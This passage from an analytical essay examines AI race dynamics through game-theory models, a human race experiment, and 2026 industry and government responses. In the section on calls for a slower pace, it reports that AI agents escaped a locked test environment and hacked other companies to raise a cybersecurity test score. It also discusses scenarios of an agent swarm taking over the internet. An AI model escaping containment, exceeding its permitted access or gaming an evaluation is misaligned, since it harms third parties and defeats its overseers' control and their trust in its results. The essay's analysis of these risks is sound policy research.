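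Developers could go further and share the research itself. Gan considers three laboratories that publish every finding about capabilities immediately. None can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds. They slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months to cover what racing laboratories cover in 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent instead of 75 percent. When Armstrong's teams know each other's positions, the danger is greatest if their capabilities are identical. Identical capabilities are safer in Gan's case because no laboratory can gain a lead by taking more risk. Gan acknowledges that real laboratories publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals could also use what they publish.

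Checking a laboratory's precautions reduces the danger much less in this model. Even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because each would still gain by going faster. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Auditors could use the accord to find out whether a company was careless, but not whether it was going too fast, because the accord sets no agreed pace.

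## Whether the level of risk or falling behind drives unsafe choices

A company's managers may cut corners on safety because they think the danger is small, or because they are afraid of losing the race even though they know the danger is large. Better evidence of danger could change their behaviour in the first case but might do little in the second. Researchers have tried to separate these motives using evolutionary models and a recent experiment with human players.

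### A race in which only the careless can fail

In the race model of Han and colleagues, two teams must complete a fixed number of steps. In every round, a safe team pays for precautions, while an unsafe team skips that expense and moves faster. Both earn a small income along the way. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together split it. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, but this risk falls only on the team that takes it.

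In a short race, the prize matters so much more than the income that the income can be ignored. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. Let 1 stand for what a safe team earns per round by splitting the prize with another safe team. Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they finish sooner, so each earns speed × (1 − setback probability). Both teams are therefore better off with safety when

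setback probability > 1 − 1/speed.

When a safe team races an unsafe one, the safe team gets nothing and the unsafe team takes the whole prize, worth 2 × speed × (1 − setback probability).

Which behaviour spreads is a separate question. Teams in the model copy others that earn more, with occasional errors. In a large population, this favours whichever strategy earns more when half the teams use each. A safe team's two possible payoffs add up to 1 + 0, and an unsafe team's add up to 3 × speed × (1 − setback probability). Safety therefore spreads when

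setback probability > 1 − 1/(3 × speed).

If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78. Restoring the small income, with the values from one of Han and colleagues' main examples, leaves the first cutoff at 0.33 and lowers the second to 0.77. The next table uses the simpler version, in which a safe team earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one.

| Setback probability | Unsafe team's payoff, safe rival | Unsafe team's payoff, unsafe rival | Better for both teams | What spreads |
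|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | safe | unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | safe | unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | safe | safe |

When the risk of a setback is 60 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent it is a stag hunt, but unsafe play still spreads because a safe team risks getting nothing. Even at 90 percent, a team that expects an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too, since a one in ten chance of half the prize is better than no chance. In this game, a team that has a setback loses only its winnings. If it also lost something it already owned, a high enough risk would make safety the better choice against any rival.

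A bigger speed advantage raises both cutoffs. When unsafe teams are three times as fast as safe ones, the cutoffs are 0.67 and 0.89. More competitors raise only the second, because a single unsafe team can take the whole prize from any number of safe ones. With five teams and a speed advantage of 1.5 times, safety spreads only when the setback probability is above 0.94. So the level of risk matters in this model, but under competition it may have to be extremely high before anyone becomes careful.

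Han and colleagues also include teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Including these teams doesn't change the cutoffs in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a decisive lead in the first round, before they can retaliate. In a very long race, income matters more than the prize, and retaliation works. With the model's usual values for income and safety costs, and no monitoring, these conditionally safe teams do better than unsafe ones once the setback probability passes 25 percent. The teams would collectively earn more by being unsafe until the probability reached 50 percent, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking between 25 and 50 percent. But their calculation counts only the teams' payoffs, not harm to anyone outside the race.

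In a variant of the model, a disaster also wipes out the safe rival's earnings. The short-race cutoffs stay the same, because a safe team that loses the race has almost no earnings to lose. In the long race, sharing the disaster makes unsafe play more successful. Conditionally safe teams now need a setback probability above 50 percent, rather than 25 percent, to prevail, because their rivals' disasters reduce their earnings and give other teams less reason to copy them.

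Who competes with whom can also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the teams on networks. When each team raced only its four neighbours on a grid, the results barely changed. When a few teams had many competitors and most had few, unsafe play between the two cutoffs became less common but did not disappear.

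The well-connected teams tended to be safe in short races, probably because their neighbours copy them. At a setback probability of 60 percent, a team surrounded by imitators earns 0.6 from each race if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that making a small number of these teams permanently safe could shift much of the population toward safety. But the benefit vanished when they divided each team's earnings by its number of competitors, so it depends on well-connected teams also being richer. The finding may be relevant to thousands of firms that build AI products, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

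### The race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this race on people. Its main analysis covers 338 online participants, who played in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose a safe or unsafe step in every round. A safe step moved the company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Each player earned 1 token if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

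Every race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the player's share of unsafe choices. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and players could see how much risk they had accumulated. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average payoffs for players who make the same choice throughout:

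| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. A player facing a 60 percent maximum should play safe only if it is at least 68 percent sure that its rival will too, while at 90 percent it needs to be only 3 percent sure. If players had only these two strategies and reasoned this way, they should have played safe far more often at 90 percent.

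Fernández Domingos and Han had registered that prediction in advance, and it failed.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Setback risk for a winner who chose unsafe at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Given the sample sizes, the result is hard to reconcile with a true drop of ten percentage points or more between 60 and 90 percent. A second registered prediction also failed. Before the race, each participant chose among six gambles of increasing risk, and that choice did not predict how often they played unsafe.

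The higher rate at 10 percent is weaker evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing how people played the first two, and 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference of about eight points is just statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allow for the pairing of players.

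Players may not have responded to the difference between 60 and 90 percent partly because they could win with very little risk. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe step is enough to finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, that step creates a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 tokens, compared with 59 for always staying safe. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any maximum risk in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis.

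### What the players responded to

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. In a regression that accounted for position and earlier choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to 70 percent. Players who began with an unsafe step were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafe later, but this link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance in the fullest analysis.

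The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. If the player had just chosen unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with an estimated increase in unsafe play. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

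The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives even weaker results. After a player's own safe choice, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose unsafe next by about a third, compared with more than four fifths in the later analysis. Both this effect and the effect of position fell just short of statistical significance. Allowing for reckless pairs may hide some real influence, because two players who keep provoking each other will look like a reckless pair. But the weaker result is still a reason not to treat the higher estimate as the size of the effect.

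The rules could also explain why players who were behind chose unsafe. A player who expects to lose faces no setback, yet still earns more in each round by choosing unsafe. A leader risks a setback, and each further unsafe choice can raise that risk. A player who only wanted to maximize expected earnings might therefore become more reckless when far behind and more careful when ahead, without any fear of losing. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player can even earn more by falling behind on purpose. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who takes one safe step and then only unsafe ones finishes a nine-round race half a step behind and keeps 16.6 tokens, compared with an average of 6.8 for matching the rival from the start.

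Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a copying model to the results. When players in the model strongly prefer to copy high earners, nearly everyone plays unsafely until the maximum risk reaches about 60 percent, and above that unsafe play drops sharply towards zero. Real players did not show this pattern. The model fit best when payoffs mattered very little, so that a player who met someone 50 tokens richer would copy that person with a probability of 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if players ignored payoffs altogether. Because copying in the fitted model is so close to random, the fit provides little support for the model's account of why people were unsafe.

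The experiment had no version without a rival or with a smaller prize for winning, so it cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, though that is plausible. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and all the races were short.

Most importantly for AI, a setback never harmed the other player. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) defends this kind of design by contrasting AI development with climate change and nuclear war, on the grounds that successful developers face more individual risks. That is reasonable for a lawsuit or a failed product, but not for an AI that escapes control and harms everyone. In the shared-loss experiments, more groups did cooperate as the risk rose from 10 to 90 percent. Those players could not profit by getting ahead of one another, so the different result might come from the shared loss, the lack of a race, or both. An experiment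 combining a race with a shared disaster would be needed to tell.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing the same race. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's choices and to being behind. Some could state the rules but not keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. The models' play is therefore a poor substitute for the missing human experiment.

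### When a laggard gambles

A developer that is behind has less to lose from a failed gamble if it expects to lose the race anyway. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this motive in a race between two states, where any disaster would harm both. Each state gradually learns more about a technology. In each period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but makes a disaster likelier too. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

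Enmity again measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A simplified example shows why it matters. Suppose a laggard that waits is certain to lose to a safe leader. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses as before. Deploying is the better choice if

enmity > chance of disaster/(chance of winning + chance of disaster),

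which is 0.25 here. If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5 percent, enmity has to be above 0.67.

In the full model, Stafford and colleagues likewise found that a laggard deploys early if it is very hostile and has a reasonable chance of success. Less hostile or less capable laggards wait unless they catch up. A hostile laggard that catches up may become more careful, because it can achieve the same performance with a safer version. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, are most reckless when they are level. This is because they choose their precautions only once, whereas the states in Stafford's model can wait and learn.

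A large gap is therefore dangerous only when the laggard still has some hope of catching up. The laggard in Fudenberg and Koh's model also races while the leader waits, but it adds no danger until it passes the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can cause the disaster by deploying its own system.

Fear of disaster still restrains the laggard here, because a more severe disaster lowers enmity. With W and L both at 1, a laggard with a 30 percent chance of winning gambles only if D is below 7, and one with a 5 percent chance gambles only if D is below 2. These thresholds assume the leader is safe. If the leader might cause a disaster too, the laggard has another reason to deploy first, as in Tan's model.

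A higher *probability* of disaster can restrain both states, sometimes abruptly. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they have as long as its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can wait in equilibrium. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a safer version. The total danger falls at both thresholds, even though the technology is riskier. A modest safety improvement could therefore increase the total danger by making states willing to deploy a version they had been afraid to use. At an enmity of 0.6, the technology has to be riskier before they hold back.

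These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might do worse. Stafford and colleagues found the same general pattern when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. Hostility and the hope of winning are enough to make a state that is behind take risks, whether or not a disaster would also harm its rival.

### Learning from a disaster that happens once

The copying models assume that teams learn from one another's results. In the models of Han and colleagues, and later of Fernández Domingos and Han, players compare *expected* payoffs, which already include the average loss from setbacks. At a setback probability of 60 percent, an unsafe team in the short race therefore appears to earn 1.2 against a safe rival. But an unsafe team that has not yet had a setback actually earns 3. A team that copied visible success would see the 3 and choose to be unsafe at any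 level of risk.

Experience can correct this mistake when a setback harms only the company that suffers it. If a hundred unsafe companies win their races and sixty of them then collapse, the others can see that carelessness often leads to collapse, provided they look at the failures as well as the survivors. Developers can't learn the risk of a single worldwide catastrophe this way, because there are no failures to observe until it happens.

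Such a record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release of a new system carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 releases without one. After 50 safe releases, a statistician relying on the record alone could not rule out with 95 percent confidence a risk of nearly 6 percent per release. Later releases may also be more dangerous than earlier ones, which would make the record even weaker evidence of their safety.

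People can take precautions against something that has never happened, but they have to reason about it. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The physicists couldn't learn the answer by watching other countries try, so they relied on calculations. Later calculations showed that Teller's were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The physicists still went ahead with the test, partly because the United States feared a German bomb.

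Developers could learn some caution from smaller accidents if those accidents had the same causes as a catastrophe. A company that loses customers because its AI deletes their files has a reason to test its products more carefully. But it may learn much less about whether it could control a far more capable system, especially if the methods that fix today's failures don't work on that system.

Developers can also copy a rival's conduct without waiting to see how it turns out. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment seem to have done this when they matched their rivals' safe and unsafe choices. Both caution and recklessness can spread this way before any disaster. In Han and colleagues' short race, a team that starts safe and waits to see what its rival does has already lost by the time it finds out.

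## What AI developers have done as warnings grew

Several leading AI companies exist partly because their founders distrusted a company that was already building AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory Google owned, could create an "AGI dictatorship," and that they did not want Musk to be able to create one either.

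Altman's premise that nobody could stop AI implies a q close to 1, which is when fear of a less careful rival most favors racing. But much of the founders' fear was of a dictator using AI, which requires an AI that works, so that part belongs in L, the loss from a rival's safe success.

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI laboratory to pause its largest projects for six months, then announced xAI that July. His actions are consistent with those of a player in a stag hunt who has concluded that the others will not hold back, but also with wanting rivals to wait while he caught up.

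Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that they hoped to make the industry safer than it would have been without them, by publishing safety methods and setting an example that others would have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." On his account, Anthropic's presence makes its rivals less likely to cause a disaster. He concedes that the method works better when the company is in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race on capabilities as well as on safety, which is a bad trade if even the best current safety practice is inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect, so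 the net result is a matter of opinion.

The founders' accounts are good evidence that distrust led people to enter the race, but poor evidence of how fear affects people in general, because those who feared AI and stayed out founded no companies to study.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies also reflect distrust of their competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its precautions for dangerous systems. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

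Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because this would add little to the total risk. The provision stated Tan's cancellation as company policy. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to separate the precautions it would take whatever others did from those it thought the whole industry needed.

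Such clauses could also encourage restraint. A company that promises to be careful only while its rivals are careful makes the kind of threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat works best when a visible breach triggers it. A clause that also covers a rival who is about to cross a line is more dangerous, because suspicion alone can trigger it.

### Officials who fear being slow

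Some US officials have said publicly that moving slowly on AI is more dangerous than losing control of it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt more AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Vice President Vance worried that if America paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

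Both statements imply that losing to China, the L of the earlier formulas, would be worse than the expected harm from an accident, though neither denies that AI is dangerous. Hegseth was talking about military systems, so his remark alone is weak evidence of policy towards AI companies. But the administration also withdrew an earlier order that required basic safety reports from those companies, and its AI Action Plan made dominance in a "global race" the main goal.

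Arbel and Tokson think this kind of talk helps create the race it describes, because each side takes the other's investment as a threat. They also doubt that a lead is worth much, since knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. If a leader's progress helps the laggard this much, the leader gains less from racing than the officials suppose. Arbel and Tokson concede that an AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a lasting one, though they doubt it. That possibility matters more now than when they wrote in May 2026, because by September Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own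 development.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay places no limits on AI development, and a government that meant to race could still publish it. But the American case for racing depends on the assumption that China will not hold back, and the essay is at least weak evidence against that assumption because it was written for the party's own members. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each country could use a hotline to learn about the other's accidents, but not how fast the other was developing AI.

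### The calls for a slower pace

The calls to slow down in 2026 followed an accident at OpenAI. On July 21, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training.

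A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort in equally conditional terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

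By September, people were asking for more. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

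A few days later, on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei argued first that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, the OpenAI agents had behaved like a devoted swarm, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

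In Tan's model, a company that blames an accident on a rival's carelessness has more reason to deploy first. Amodei instead said every frontier company should act as though this incident had happened to it, and pointed out that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. A company that sees the incident this way has less reason to race. The incident, the clearest warning shot so far, therefore led at least one competitor to ask for restraint.

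Amodei also said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He thought an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. This matches the theoretical models in which restraint depends on what developers can learn by waiting. It also means a person can become more willing to slow down without becoming more afraid.

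His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because competition law may forbid some agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step alone. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call, and that Altman backed shared standards and independent auditors but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

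### What the companies gave up

Supporting a slowdown costs very little. The table separates statements from acts that slowed somebody's work.

| Step in 2026 | Whom it binds | What it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | nobody | nothing |
| OpenAI's pause after the July breach | OpenAI | its own training, for a time |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic, September | Anthropic | nothing directly |
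| OpenAI's delay after another breach, September | OpenAI | training of its most powerful models |
| White House accord, September | six companies, voluntarily | nothing |
| Anthropic's delay, announced in November | Anthropic | training of its next model, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November | Anthropic | use of each new frontier model in AI research |
| Proposed 60-to-90-day wait | every frontier developer, if Congress agrees | the same use, for longer |

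The accord was the only one of these steps that the main American competitors took together. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start."

Both of OpenAI's interruptions followed failures of its own systems. The company had to fix those failures anyway, and they exposed it to blame that its rivals did not share. The interruptions therefore fit theoretical models in which a private risk encourages caution, and provide less evidence about the effect of fearing a common disaster. Anthropic's delay is a better test of that effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern of one, had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest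 stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then.

The 14-day wait is less convincing. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the November essay.

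Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a far more dangerous kind. If so, waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which just reaches the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

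The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly the difference between what Anthropic will do alone and what its leader, Amodei, says he would accept if every developer had to do the same. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want the common rule but do nothing alone. Anthropic did a little alone, and Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that the company may lengthen.

It is unclear how much harm even the six-week delay did. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect serious harm. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and investors may have been pleased that the company looked less likely to have an accident. If restraint does a company this little harm, it is a weak signal of the company's intentions.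 It would also be good news, because companies would lose less by slowing down than they fear.

Anthropic was also in a good position to wait because it had released one of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9. In the theoretical models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, the leading developer is the first to find restraint worthwhile.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models quickly. Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Hassabis had supported the September call, released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that month that it was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI had released two new models a few days earlier. This pace looks like racing, but companies do most of the work on a model before releasing it, so these releases are a poor test of whether the September calls had any effect. A slowdown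 that began in autumn would mostly show up as fewer or later releases in 2027.

A company that withholds a model from the public isn't necessarily showing restraint either, because it can still use the model to build the next one. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use. When a company does this, its rivals see less of its progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fear of releasing a dangerous product could therefore make the race more secret without slowing it.

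### Rules for everyone and the charge of self-interest

On November 30, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before companies use new models to help build better ones, and measures to pace frontier development. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as an agreement Altman and Brockman want among the laboratories. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praise competition for driving progress. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of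 the future*, reads the proposal as an elaborate way of setting no limits.

Amodei's plan got "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Big companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. A rule that keeps companies in their current positions also benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

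Details of the plan count against the simplest version of this charge. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. The proposed waiting period would also hurt the developer with the best model most and give laggards time to catch up.

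The charge is stronger when applied to Amodei's policy positions. He supports export controls on chips, and Willison reports that he called for a crackdown on "distillation," in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Both measures would hold back competitors, but they might also be sensible if those competitors are careless, so it is hard to tell whether the motive is safety or competitive advantage.

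Asking for a binding rule also says little about whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since players in both may want one. Bueno de Mesquita's point about self-interested support for regulation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, helps explain why some leaders ask for rules while investing billions in AI. But a rule's effects don't show whether a firm that wants it is selfish or sincere, since either kind of firm could want a rule that makes everyone safer or one that protects its profits. The evaluators are a somewhat better sign of sincerity, because they let rivals verify what Anthropic does without letting Anthropic see what its rivals do.

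However, Amodei will not stop building. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are so great, and he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If he came to think otherwise, he writes, Anthropic would stop. So even one of the industry's most prominent advocates of slowing down is choosing between two speeds, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, rather than between building and pausing.

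### Whether competition rewards safety work

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that a race doesn't have to make AI less safe, because pressure to release better models has given companies strong reasons to improve alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. One product of this work is Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through realistic situations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behavior. A second model then scores the results. During 2025, scores for misaligned behavior fell substantially for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as the models became more capable. Rinehart notes that xAI was an exception.

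Amodei says competition for staff can also encourage responsible practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers.

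Both mechanisms depend on what customers and employees can see. A developer loses business when its model visibly misbehaves, so it has a private reason to be cautious about that risk. But customers cannot see whether a company has reduced the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Better scores may also partly reflect developers learning to pass the test.

Rinehart warned in April that the improvement might not continue as models became much more capable. The agents escaped three months later, and by September Amodei had concluded that investing in safety while competing at full speed was no longer enough. Competition may well have made AI products safer in 2025, but Amodei, one of the main proponents of a race to the top, now thinks the race also needs a limit on its speed.

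### Danger and prize rising together

This history could show whether fear restrains developers only if they had become more afraid while nothing else changed, which did not happen in 2026. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reports, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions," while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. When the potential reward and the danger grow in proportion, a developer's choice may not change at all. Continued racing therefore does not show that fear has no effect, since developers might have raced even faster without it.

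The restraint is just as hard to interpret. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had their own incidents to explain, worried employees, and a Congress about to change hands amid growing calls for restrictions. A company might slow down for any of these reasons. Coxon's departure makes interpretation harder still, because if the most frightened people leave, those who remain will tend to be less afraid or more confident in their precautions, whatever the evidence of danger.

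Anthropic's delay may provide a clearer test than anything so far, because the company has to decide in January 2027 whether its safety work is good enough to start training. If rivals have overtaken it during the delay and it starts training with the work unfinished, that would be strong evidence that competition outweighs its fear of catastrophe. If OpenAI or Google announces a matching delay before then, one developer's restraint will have made it easier for another to hold back.
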